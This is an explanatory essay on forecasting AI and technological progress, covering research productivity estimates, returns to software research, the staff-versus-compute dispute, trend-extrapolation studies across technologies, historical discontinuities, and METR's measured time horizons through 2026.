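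When the growth rate of research effort changes, progress takes time to adjust. If effort doubles every D years, the doubling time of efficiency moves halfway to its final value every D/λ years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that moving halfway takes only months in AI, because compute grows quickly. In the US economy, where research effort has doubled about every 16 years since the 1930s, it would take 16 years even if λ were 1.

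### Moore's law and its researchers

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of college-educated workers. This method treats money spent on equipment as if it had been spent on researchers.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The paper estimates the effective number of researchers from research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. That number rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while transistor counts grew by a steady 35% a year. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971.

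The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which spending is included. It is 8-fold using the narrowest measure of the whole industry's spending and 26-fold using the broadest. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall, but that is misleading because Intel was a start-up in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had declined almost everywhere they looked. In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, but productivity growth did not increase. They calculate that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, although one of two measures for cotton rose. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people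 for each published clinical trial to just over one by 2006. Research in a field may therefore get easier before it gets harder, which an equation with a fixed β cannot capture.

A steep fall in research productivity does not mean that a field is running out of ideas. With λ set to 1, β was only about 0.2 for semiconductors, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy. That makes r about 5 for semiconductors and 0.3 for the economy. Research productivity in semiconductors fell quickly because firms expanded their research so much, since better chips were worth the cost.

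If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, transistor counts would have doubled about 10 times by 2014 instead of 21 or 22, according to the equation with β at 0.2. Chips would then have had about 1,000 times as many transistors as in 1971, rather than about 3 million times. Someone who extrapolated the trend without looking at research spending would have been right for four decades, but only because firms kept spending more.

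AI has relied on much faster growth in research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled every year would employ nearly everyone on Earth within 13 years. If progress depends on that growth, it will slow unless something else, such as AI itself, supplies the effort.

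### Are ideas really harder to find?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the answer depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. The same data also fit the assumption that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, which would mean that research productivity rose 64,197-fold over the period.

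The equation allows for both. With β at 0.2, each researcher adds more transistors than before but produces a smaller percentage increase. The choice between these measures affects whether people should say that ideas are "harder to find", but it does not change the forecast. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

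Guzey and colleagues' complaint about inconsistency is stronger. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life gained because life expectancy had risen in roughly a straight line. Crop yields had also risen in a straight line, but they measured those in percentage growth. If a study always uses the measure on which past progress looks steady, research productivity will appear to fall wherever the number of researchers has grown. The finding that it falls nearly everywhere is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

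Another objection is that a single technology is weak evidence about a whole field. Guzey and colleagues note that economists a century ago would have had to study relays or vacuum tubes, and could not have known that transistors would replace them. Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they also studied the whole economy. But their measure there is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and many things besides research affect it.

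*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tried to determine whether ideas or growth had become harder to find by linking patents to census records for all US firms with employees. Patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. A 1% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with a 0.26% increase in patents at the start of the period and a 0.48% increase at the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The part of growth that patents did not explain declined.

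Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. Unpatented ideas might have become harder to find. They also confirm that research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, so forecasters still cannot assume that more research will bring faster growth. But if regulation or market structure held growth back, the economy-wide β of 3.4 includes their effects, and forecasters should not apply it to AI.

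The most basic problem is that there is little evidence in the US data that research affects productivity. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) refitted the equation to the figures of Bloom and colleagues for 1948 to 2014. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data gave only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect. The data give a fairly precise estimate of r only if we assume that λ is positive. That estimate is about 0.25, close to the earlier result.

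### Estimates for software

The easiest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency (A) by the growth rate of effort (E). This is accurate once progress has settled at its long-run rate, but it can be badly wrong before then. Erdil and colleagues show this with Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have kept unusually detailed records. They measured A by converting Stockfish's improvement in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into an equivalent saving in computing time, and E by counting the test runs per day on the project's shared testing platform.

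Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple method gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole equation to 255 data points gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimates probably differ because λ was only 0.39. At that value, the doubling time takes nearly eight years to move halfway to its final value, and the data covered only about eleven years. Stockfish was still improving faster than its growth in testing could sustain, which raised the simple method's estimate of the return to research.

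For four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who had published on each subject, and combined these data with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β.

| Area | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
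| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty, because they depend on the equation being correct and on the number of authors being a good measure of effort. The figure for SAT solvers is especially rough, because Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time from a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware had followed Moore's law.

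Estimates of r also depend on whom one counts. Someone estimating r for chess programs could count the developers of the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the smaller group usually grows much faster, which gives a lower r. Progress may also increase research effort, since people join a field when it is already advancing rapidly. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that had changed research effort in computer chess without otherwise affecting progress, but found nothing suitable.

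*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses these estimates to set its default r for software at 1.25, although most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1. Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal if AI systems supply the research effort themselves.

### Estimates for AI, and the dispute over people and compute

For AI as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues use the simple method. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research effort also triples, so

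r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Both figures are uncertain. Published estimates of the growth in efficiency range from about 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. With effort tripling each year, r would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Gundlach and colleagues showed that the growth in efficiency also depends on which older method researchers compare against and how much compute they use.

Research effort is even harder to define, because AI researchers need computers as well as ideas. Bloom and colleagues converted all spending into an equivalent number of people. In contrast, Whitfill and colleagues' main model uses experimental compute as the only input. They consider this plausible if compute is the main constraint on research, but they chose it partly for simplicity. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) counts both people in AI-related jobs and the computing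 equipment they use.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by averaging their growth rates, weighted by how much companies spend on each. The reasoning is that a company that spends twice as much on compute as on staff should get about twice as much progress from 1% more compute as from 1% more staff. Otherwise, it could progress faster by moving money from one to the other. Companies do not publish these spending shares, but one estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models.

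The table shows how r depends on the definition of effort if efficiency triples every year. It assumes that staff grows two- to threefold a year and compute 3.3-fold, the estimated growth rate of the total stock of AI chips. The last row assumes that the number of experiments companies can run near the size of their largest models has not grown, because those models have grown as fast as research compute.

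| What counts as research effort | Growth in effort per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 2- to 3-fold | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Compute only | 3.3-fold | 0.9 |
| One-third staff, two-thirds compute | About 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Half staff, half near-frontier experiments | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 2.0 to 3.2 |

An estimate of r based on staff alone can mislead even when it is close to the others. Suppose the true r is 1, staff and compute matter equally, staff doubles every year and compute grows 3.3-fold. Efficiency then grows about 2.6-fold a year. Someone who counted only staff would calculate an r of 1.36 and expect each doubling of staff to produce 1.36 doublings of efficiency. But if compute stayed the same, doubling the staff would eventually produce only half a doubling, or a gain of about 41%. The staff-only estimate is nearly three times too high because it includes the effect of growing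 compute. The computer vision estimate above may have the same flaw, since it counts authors but not their compute. The chess estimate may have the opposite flaw, because it counts tests but not the programmers who came up with the ideas to test.

This calculation assumes that extra staff can partly make up for a lack of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far that is true by estimating the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to staff when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. A value above 1 means each input can readily replace the other. A value of 0 means research needs them in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra compute achieve nothing.

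Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity was 2.58 when they measured compute as an amount of arithmetic, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run.

The two results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as one would expect if compute can replace people. But the largest models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

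The answer probably depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for small experiments in their second version, but they assume that these have stayed equally informative over time.

They cannot tell from their data which of the two versions is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticities if the true ratio were constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the years. The staff figures also include employees who do no research.

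Past growth gives little help in working out whether staff or compute matters more, because the two have grown together. Forecasters can still use an r estimated from those years to describe what happens if both keep growing. They cannot use it to predict what would happen if compute growth slowed while companies kept hiring, or if AI systems added a great deal of research labour without any new chips.

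The balance of inputs may already be changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues still assumed that effort was tripling each year, because they thought these tools were probably a small part of total spending. If the tools are now a large part, effort is more than tripling each year, and dividing the same efficiency growth by this faster effort growth would give a lower r.

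Companies could find out more by randomly varying how much staff and compute they give research teams, though Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

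## How well past trends have predicted other technologies

Forecasters who cannot measure the returns to research can still assume that a technology will keep improving at its past rate. Researchers have tested this method on decades of records for products as different as transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer.

### Why a lucky year lasts

Suppose a product costs $100 and its cost has been falling by 20% a year. If the trend continues, it will cost $80 next year and $64 the year after. Then an unexpected invention brings next year's cost down to $60. The engineers will still have the invention the year after, so the cost is more likely to fall another 20%, to about $48, than to rise to the $64 predicted by the old trend line.

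Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast in the second way, using a model called a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is its average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling), and n_t is a random shock. The model suits cumulative progress because each year starts from the level the last one reached, so shocks persist. If an invention puts a technology a year ahead of schedule, every later milestone also comes a year early, unless other shocks cancel it out. The order of past shocks doesn't affect today's cost, because the model simply adds them up.

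To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond estimate μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and assume it will continue. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and if each has variance σ², they add σ²τ to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also imperfect, with variance σ²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake τ times, which adds σ²τ²/m. So the variance of the forecast error is approximately

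σ²(τ + τ²/m)

If σ is 0.3, m is 5 and τ is 5, the variance is 0.09 × (5 + 25/5) = 0.9. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.95, and e^0.95 is about 2.6. The actual cost therefore has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 2.6 of the forecast. Half of the variance comes from future shocks and half from not knowing the true trend.

A σ of 0.3 is typical of computer hardware. Farmer and Lafond estimate σ at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard drives and 0.38 for DRAM, a common type of computer memory. The table shows one standard deviation as a factor when σ is 0.3.

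| Years ahead | From 5 yearly changes | From 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.7 |

A longer record hardly improves next year's forecast but greatly improves distant ones, as long as the underlying rate of progress has not changed.

### Testing the forecasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means using only the data from before a past date to forecast what came after it. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every possible starting year, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Many of these overlap, so Farmer and Lafond judged the results against simulated technologies that followed the model exactly.

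Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but they were larger for two reasons. First, a forecaster has to estimate σ from the same five changes, which may come from an unusually calm period. Estimating σ this way doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated variance. Second, good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less often. That roughly doubled the squared error again. Together, these effects turn the factor of 2.6 in the example into about 6.7, though a few very large errors account for part of the increase.

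Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the second effect to match the errors they observed, so the overall size of the errors is not much of a test of their model. A single value worked for forecasts of almost every length from 1 to 20 years, which is better evidence. Forecasts also improved as m rose from 4 to 16, as they should if each technology's rate of improvement stays roughly constant. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

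The price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, adjusted for inflation. Farmer and Lafond used the model to forecast that it would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

The results are less reassuring about whether a technology will improve at all. Farmer and Lafond used the full records to exclude 13 technologies whose costs had risen, including crude oil and nuclear power. A forecaster in 1970 could not have done that, so the tests show how well people can predict how fast costs will fall only for technologies that do get cheaper.

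Experts have often done worse than simple trends. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. By contrast, *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections underestimated how fast the costs of solar panels and batteries would fall. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) cites a comparison across energy technologies in which forecasts based on past costs and production were more accurate than expert judgement.

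### Does time drive progress, or production?

Moore's law originally described transistor counts, but forecasters also use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law says instead that the cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If y is the cost of one unit, t is time and x is the number of units ever made, then

Moore's law: y = B e^(−kt)

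Wright's law: y = B x^(−w)

The constants B, k and w differ between technologies. Theodore Wright proposed the second law in 1936 after studying aircraft factories. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at how manufacturers made a fixed design more cheaply. Later researchers extended the law to products whose designs also change, as those of AI models do.

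Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well the two laws and four alternatives would have predicted the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. One alternative, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past costs well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

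Wright's law and Moore's law do about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, report that the logarithm of solar panel prices fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. Under Wright's law, the ratio of these rates, 0.38, means that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 23%. Production doubles every 2.2 years at that growth rate, and Moore's law implies the same price fall over that period, so these data cannot distinguish the two laws.

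Lafond and colleagues tested this further with 51 technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Wright's law would have a clearer advantage if production grew unevenly, but cumulative production smooths out good and bad years, so its growth is usually nearly exponential.

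The direction of causation is also unclear. Manufacturers may learn to make solar panels more cheaply by making more of them, but people also buy more panels when they are cheaper. A government that subsidises production to cut costs is relying on the first explanation. Someone forecasting the price in five years can mostly ignore the question if production keeps growing as before.

A technology can also follow Wright's law closely and still change pace. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching payloads into space fits the law almost perfectly, yet a statistical test suggests that costs have fallen faster with experience since about 2010. Forecasters must also decide whose experience to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which studies equipment for making hydrogen, shows that different reasonable assumptions about how much one region or design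 learns from another lead to quite different forecasts, even with the same learning rate. To apply Wright's law to AI, forecasters would have to decide how much each company learns from its rivals' training runs.

### How often does progress jump?

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that errors were more extreme than their model allowed. But they mostly studied the costs of established products, and the best performance ever achieved might improve more erratically. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected historical cases of sudden progress in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) to see how likely a jump in AI might be. The project last updated it substantially in 2020.

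The researchers searched for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures that should show the jump, and gathered earlier data. They then calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new result came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention raises the record to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the researchers judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

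They examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities.

| Event | Measure | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | Size of ships | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
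| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

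Some of these jumps came from steady progress that showed up in the record only after it passed a threshold. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) explains that the first aeroplane, in 1903, was about as fast as a good ocean liner but could not fly across an ocean. By the time planes had the range to cross the Atlantic, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. A forecaster could have seen the jump coming by tracking the speed and range of planes, but not by tracking Atlantic crossings alone.

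The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher fits to earlier progress. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a curve steeper than exponential, and by that standard the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

None of the large jumps came from computing or AI. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in how much data people could send over long distances between 1840 and 2015. AlexNet, the network that won over AI researchers in 2012, did not count as a discontinuity either, but the trend was very short because the contest it won had only two earlier years of results. The survey also did not complete a case study of Go, although *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts as calling recent Go programs a particularly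 important case to check. Grace acknowledges that two AI trends are not many.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them rarer in fields that already move fast. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold a year, ten years of progress is a 59,000-fold gain. An overnight 100-fold gain would equal about four years of progress and fall below the survey's threshold, though people who use the technology might still find it shocking.

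The researchers chose most of their cases because they expected to find jumps, and Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for good examples. Their finding that 32% of trends had a large, robust jump is therefore more like an upper limit for ordinary technologies. Discontinuities of at least ten years were also much more common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 per trend, than in other measures, which averaged 0.7. In a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which surveys a separate list of technologies, someone from AI Impacts says that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so counting the whole category as discontinuous when only one of them jumps exaggerates how common jumps are.

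Other choices by AI Impacts could make jumps look too rare. It followed some trends for only part of their history, and it treats the first appearance of something separately, because going from zero to one would count as infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. An ability that no earlier AI system had would pose the same problem.

The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump each year. Some trends span thousands of years, and most of the discontinuities came after 1800, so this average may be too low for modern technologies. The jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in the average trend, and they often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace suggests that anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress,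 though this is based on only a quick check of the data.

### Can anyone predict what nobody yet knows?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that logic alone limits forecasts of this kind. In *La miseria del historicismo* (1972), the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. If both premises hold, nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If someone could state today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow, people would already know it. Popper also claimed to have proved that no person, machine or society of predictors can scientifically predict its own future results.

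Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise, that we cannot predict future knowledge, is partly true by definition, because "future knowledge" can mean things nobody knows yet. That definition does not show how much of the science of 2050 will be new, or rule out correct guesses about what scientists will come to accept. The article also mentions a milder reply, that people can foresee the general shape of an invention without its details. For example, some people predicted television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build it.

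Cost forecasts need even less than that. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a rate of improvement may be predictable even though the discoveries behind it are not, especially when it comes from many small inventions. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts used no information about what engineers would invent, yet their errors followed a fairly regular pattern, a result that Popper's argument does not refute.

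A technology's past rate of progress may not last, because one discovery can change it. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. The highest temperature at which any known superconductor worked had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. The record then rose by an average of 5.7 degrees a year. A forecast based on the earlier trend or the accepted theory would have missed this change.

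Popper accepted predictions of what will happen under certain conditions. In practice, as Jordan (1963) argues in *Philosophy and Ideology*, forecasts based on trends are unreliable because people rarely know all the conditions a trend depends on, so they cannot tell how long it will continue. Moore's law, for example, depended on chip makers expanding their research 18-fold.

### What makes AI harder to extrapolate

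As in these technologies, AI researchers build on earlier work, but capability indexes and METR's time horizons cover only a few years. Companies release many models each year, but extra data points don't make up for a short record. In a random walk, the estimate of the average rate depends only on the first and last points, so sixty monthly changes over five years leave a forecaster just as uncertain about that rate as five yearly changes do. The monthly data only help estimate the size of the shocks.

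Faster progress also tends to be less steady. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that σ was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. If AI fits that pattern and the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, σ would be about 0.86. A five-year forecast based on five yearly changes would then have a standard deviation of about 15-fold, even before allowing for the other problems that made real errors larger. That error is still smaller than the 243-fold gain the trend implies over five years, and is equal to about two and a half years of progress.

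Correcting for changes in what people measure is harder. Nagy and colleagues used only technologies whose unit stayed the same throughout the record, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Farmer and Lafond give television sets as a bad example because their quality has risen so much. A capability index can join old and new AI benchmarks, but it has no natural unit, and a trend that is straight on one scale may curve on another. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is closer to an ordinary unit cost, though estimates of how fast it falls differ widely.

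The most important difference between AI and earlier technologies may be how fast AI's inputs are growing. Among Lafond and colleagues' 51 technologies, cumulative production grew fastest for laser diodes, at about 2.3-fold a year. The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year, faster than anything in those historical tests. The tests also provide little evidence about what happens when such growth slows, because production seldom fell much in those records.

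Suppose that efficiency triples every year while cumulative training compute grows fivefold. Moore's law and Wright's law, with an exponent w of about 0.68, then fit the past equally well. If growth then slows so that cumulative compute only doubles each year, Moore's law still predicts a 243-fold gain in efficiency over the next five years, but Wright's law predicts only about 11-fold. A forecaster who extrapolates AI progress by date alone is therefore assuming either that compute will keep growing as fast as before or that its growth makes no difference.

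## Extrapolating measured AI capability

The best-known forecast of AI capability by date extrapolates METR's record of time horizons. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour, and METR estimated that horizons had been doubling every seven months. By November 2026 it had measured horizons of up to 27 hours, almost four times as long as that trend implied.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

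METR asks skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The professionals start with little background on the project, so someone who already knew it would often be quicker. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks it used in the first half of 2026, and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

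A task counts as long only if it is a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

Each model attempts every task about six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

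Suppose β is 0.6 and a model's 50% horizon is 60 minutes. The curve then gives the model a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, or about a fifth of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's original paper, found about the same ratio in real models.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models that were the best at their release, and fits a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, this exponential trend fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR uses release dates only in this last step. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the way METR calculates each horizon does not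 force the growth to look exponential.

### How the 2025 trend has held up

When METR announced the paper in March 2025, it extrapolated that in under five years AI agents would complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Twenty months later, there is enough data for a first test. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives about 7 hours in November 2026, and a doubling time of four months gives 32. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On the seven-month trend, models would have reached 27 hours in about December 2027.

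The four-month trend came within 20% of the result, but this was not a successful prediction. METR's headline doubling time was seven months, based on all the models since 2019. The original paper also contained signs of a doubling time of about four months, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecaster in 2025 therefore had to choose between a long record of slower growth and a short record of faster growth, without data to show that the short one would turn out to be the better guide.

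The tasks also changed during those twenty months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original 170 tasks with a set of 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and compared the trends.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
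| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. In the other rows, measured progress became about 20% faster, although the models were largely the same. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

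If the November 2026 change of tasks had effects of the same size, the 27 hours could have been from about 17 to 63 hours on the earlier tasks. Even 17 hours is well above the 7 hours the slower trend implied, so that trend was almost certainly too slow. The close match with the four-month trend may be partly luck.

The November update also estimated that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is between the two recent rates in the January revision, so the fast pace has continued, with no clear sign of a further speed-up. If this pace continues, models' horizons will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, around September 2027. Under the seven-month trend, they would reach that length in mid-2029.

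A single result can mislead a forecaster who is watching for a change of pace. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed a horizon of more than 100 hours by December. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January guess, though METR measured it on different tasks.

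### The capability index gives a second trend

Epoch AI's capability index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, also shows faster progress. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best models had gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year since. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes METR's study of Anthropic, progress in the company's models has since sped up again, to about twice its earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

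Horizons and index scores are closely related, so forecasters use one to predict the other. If each extra point on the index multiplies the horizon by the same factor, a steady gain in points produces exponential growth in the horizon, and doubling the points gained per year halves the horizon's doubling time. METR's horizons do not show this halving in 2026. They are still compatible with the study's result, because the study covered a single company and METR's horizons cover public models from several.

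The index has no natural unit, so anyone who says that progress has doubled in speed assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point in the middle.

### Does each doubling mean the same?

Time horizons have a natural unit, but a similar problem affects them. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, refitted METR's data on 26 models without that assumption. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for every model, and estimated its shape from the data.

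The curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AI. A model therefore needed only a modest improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but a much larger one to raise it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

On all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian used, this version predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's approach did. It made the most difference for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

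They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after a change of scale. METR's straight line may therefore describe steady gains in ability even better than it describes time horizons.

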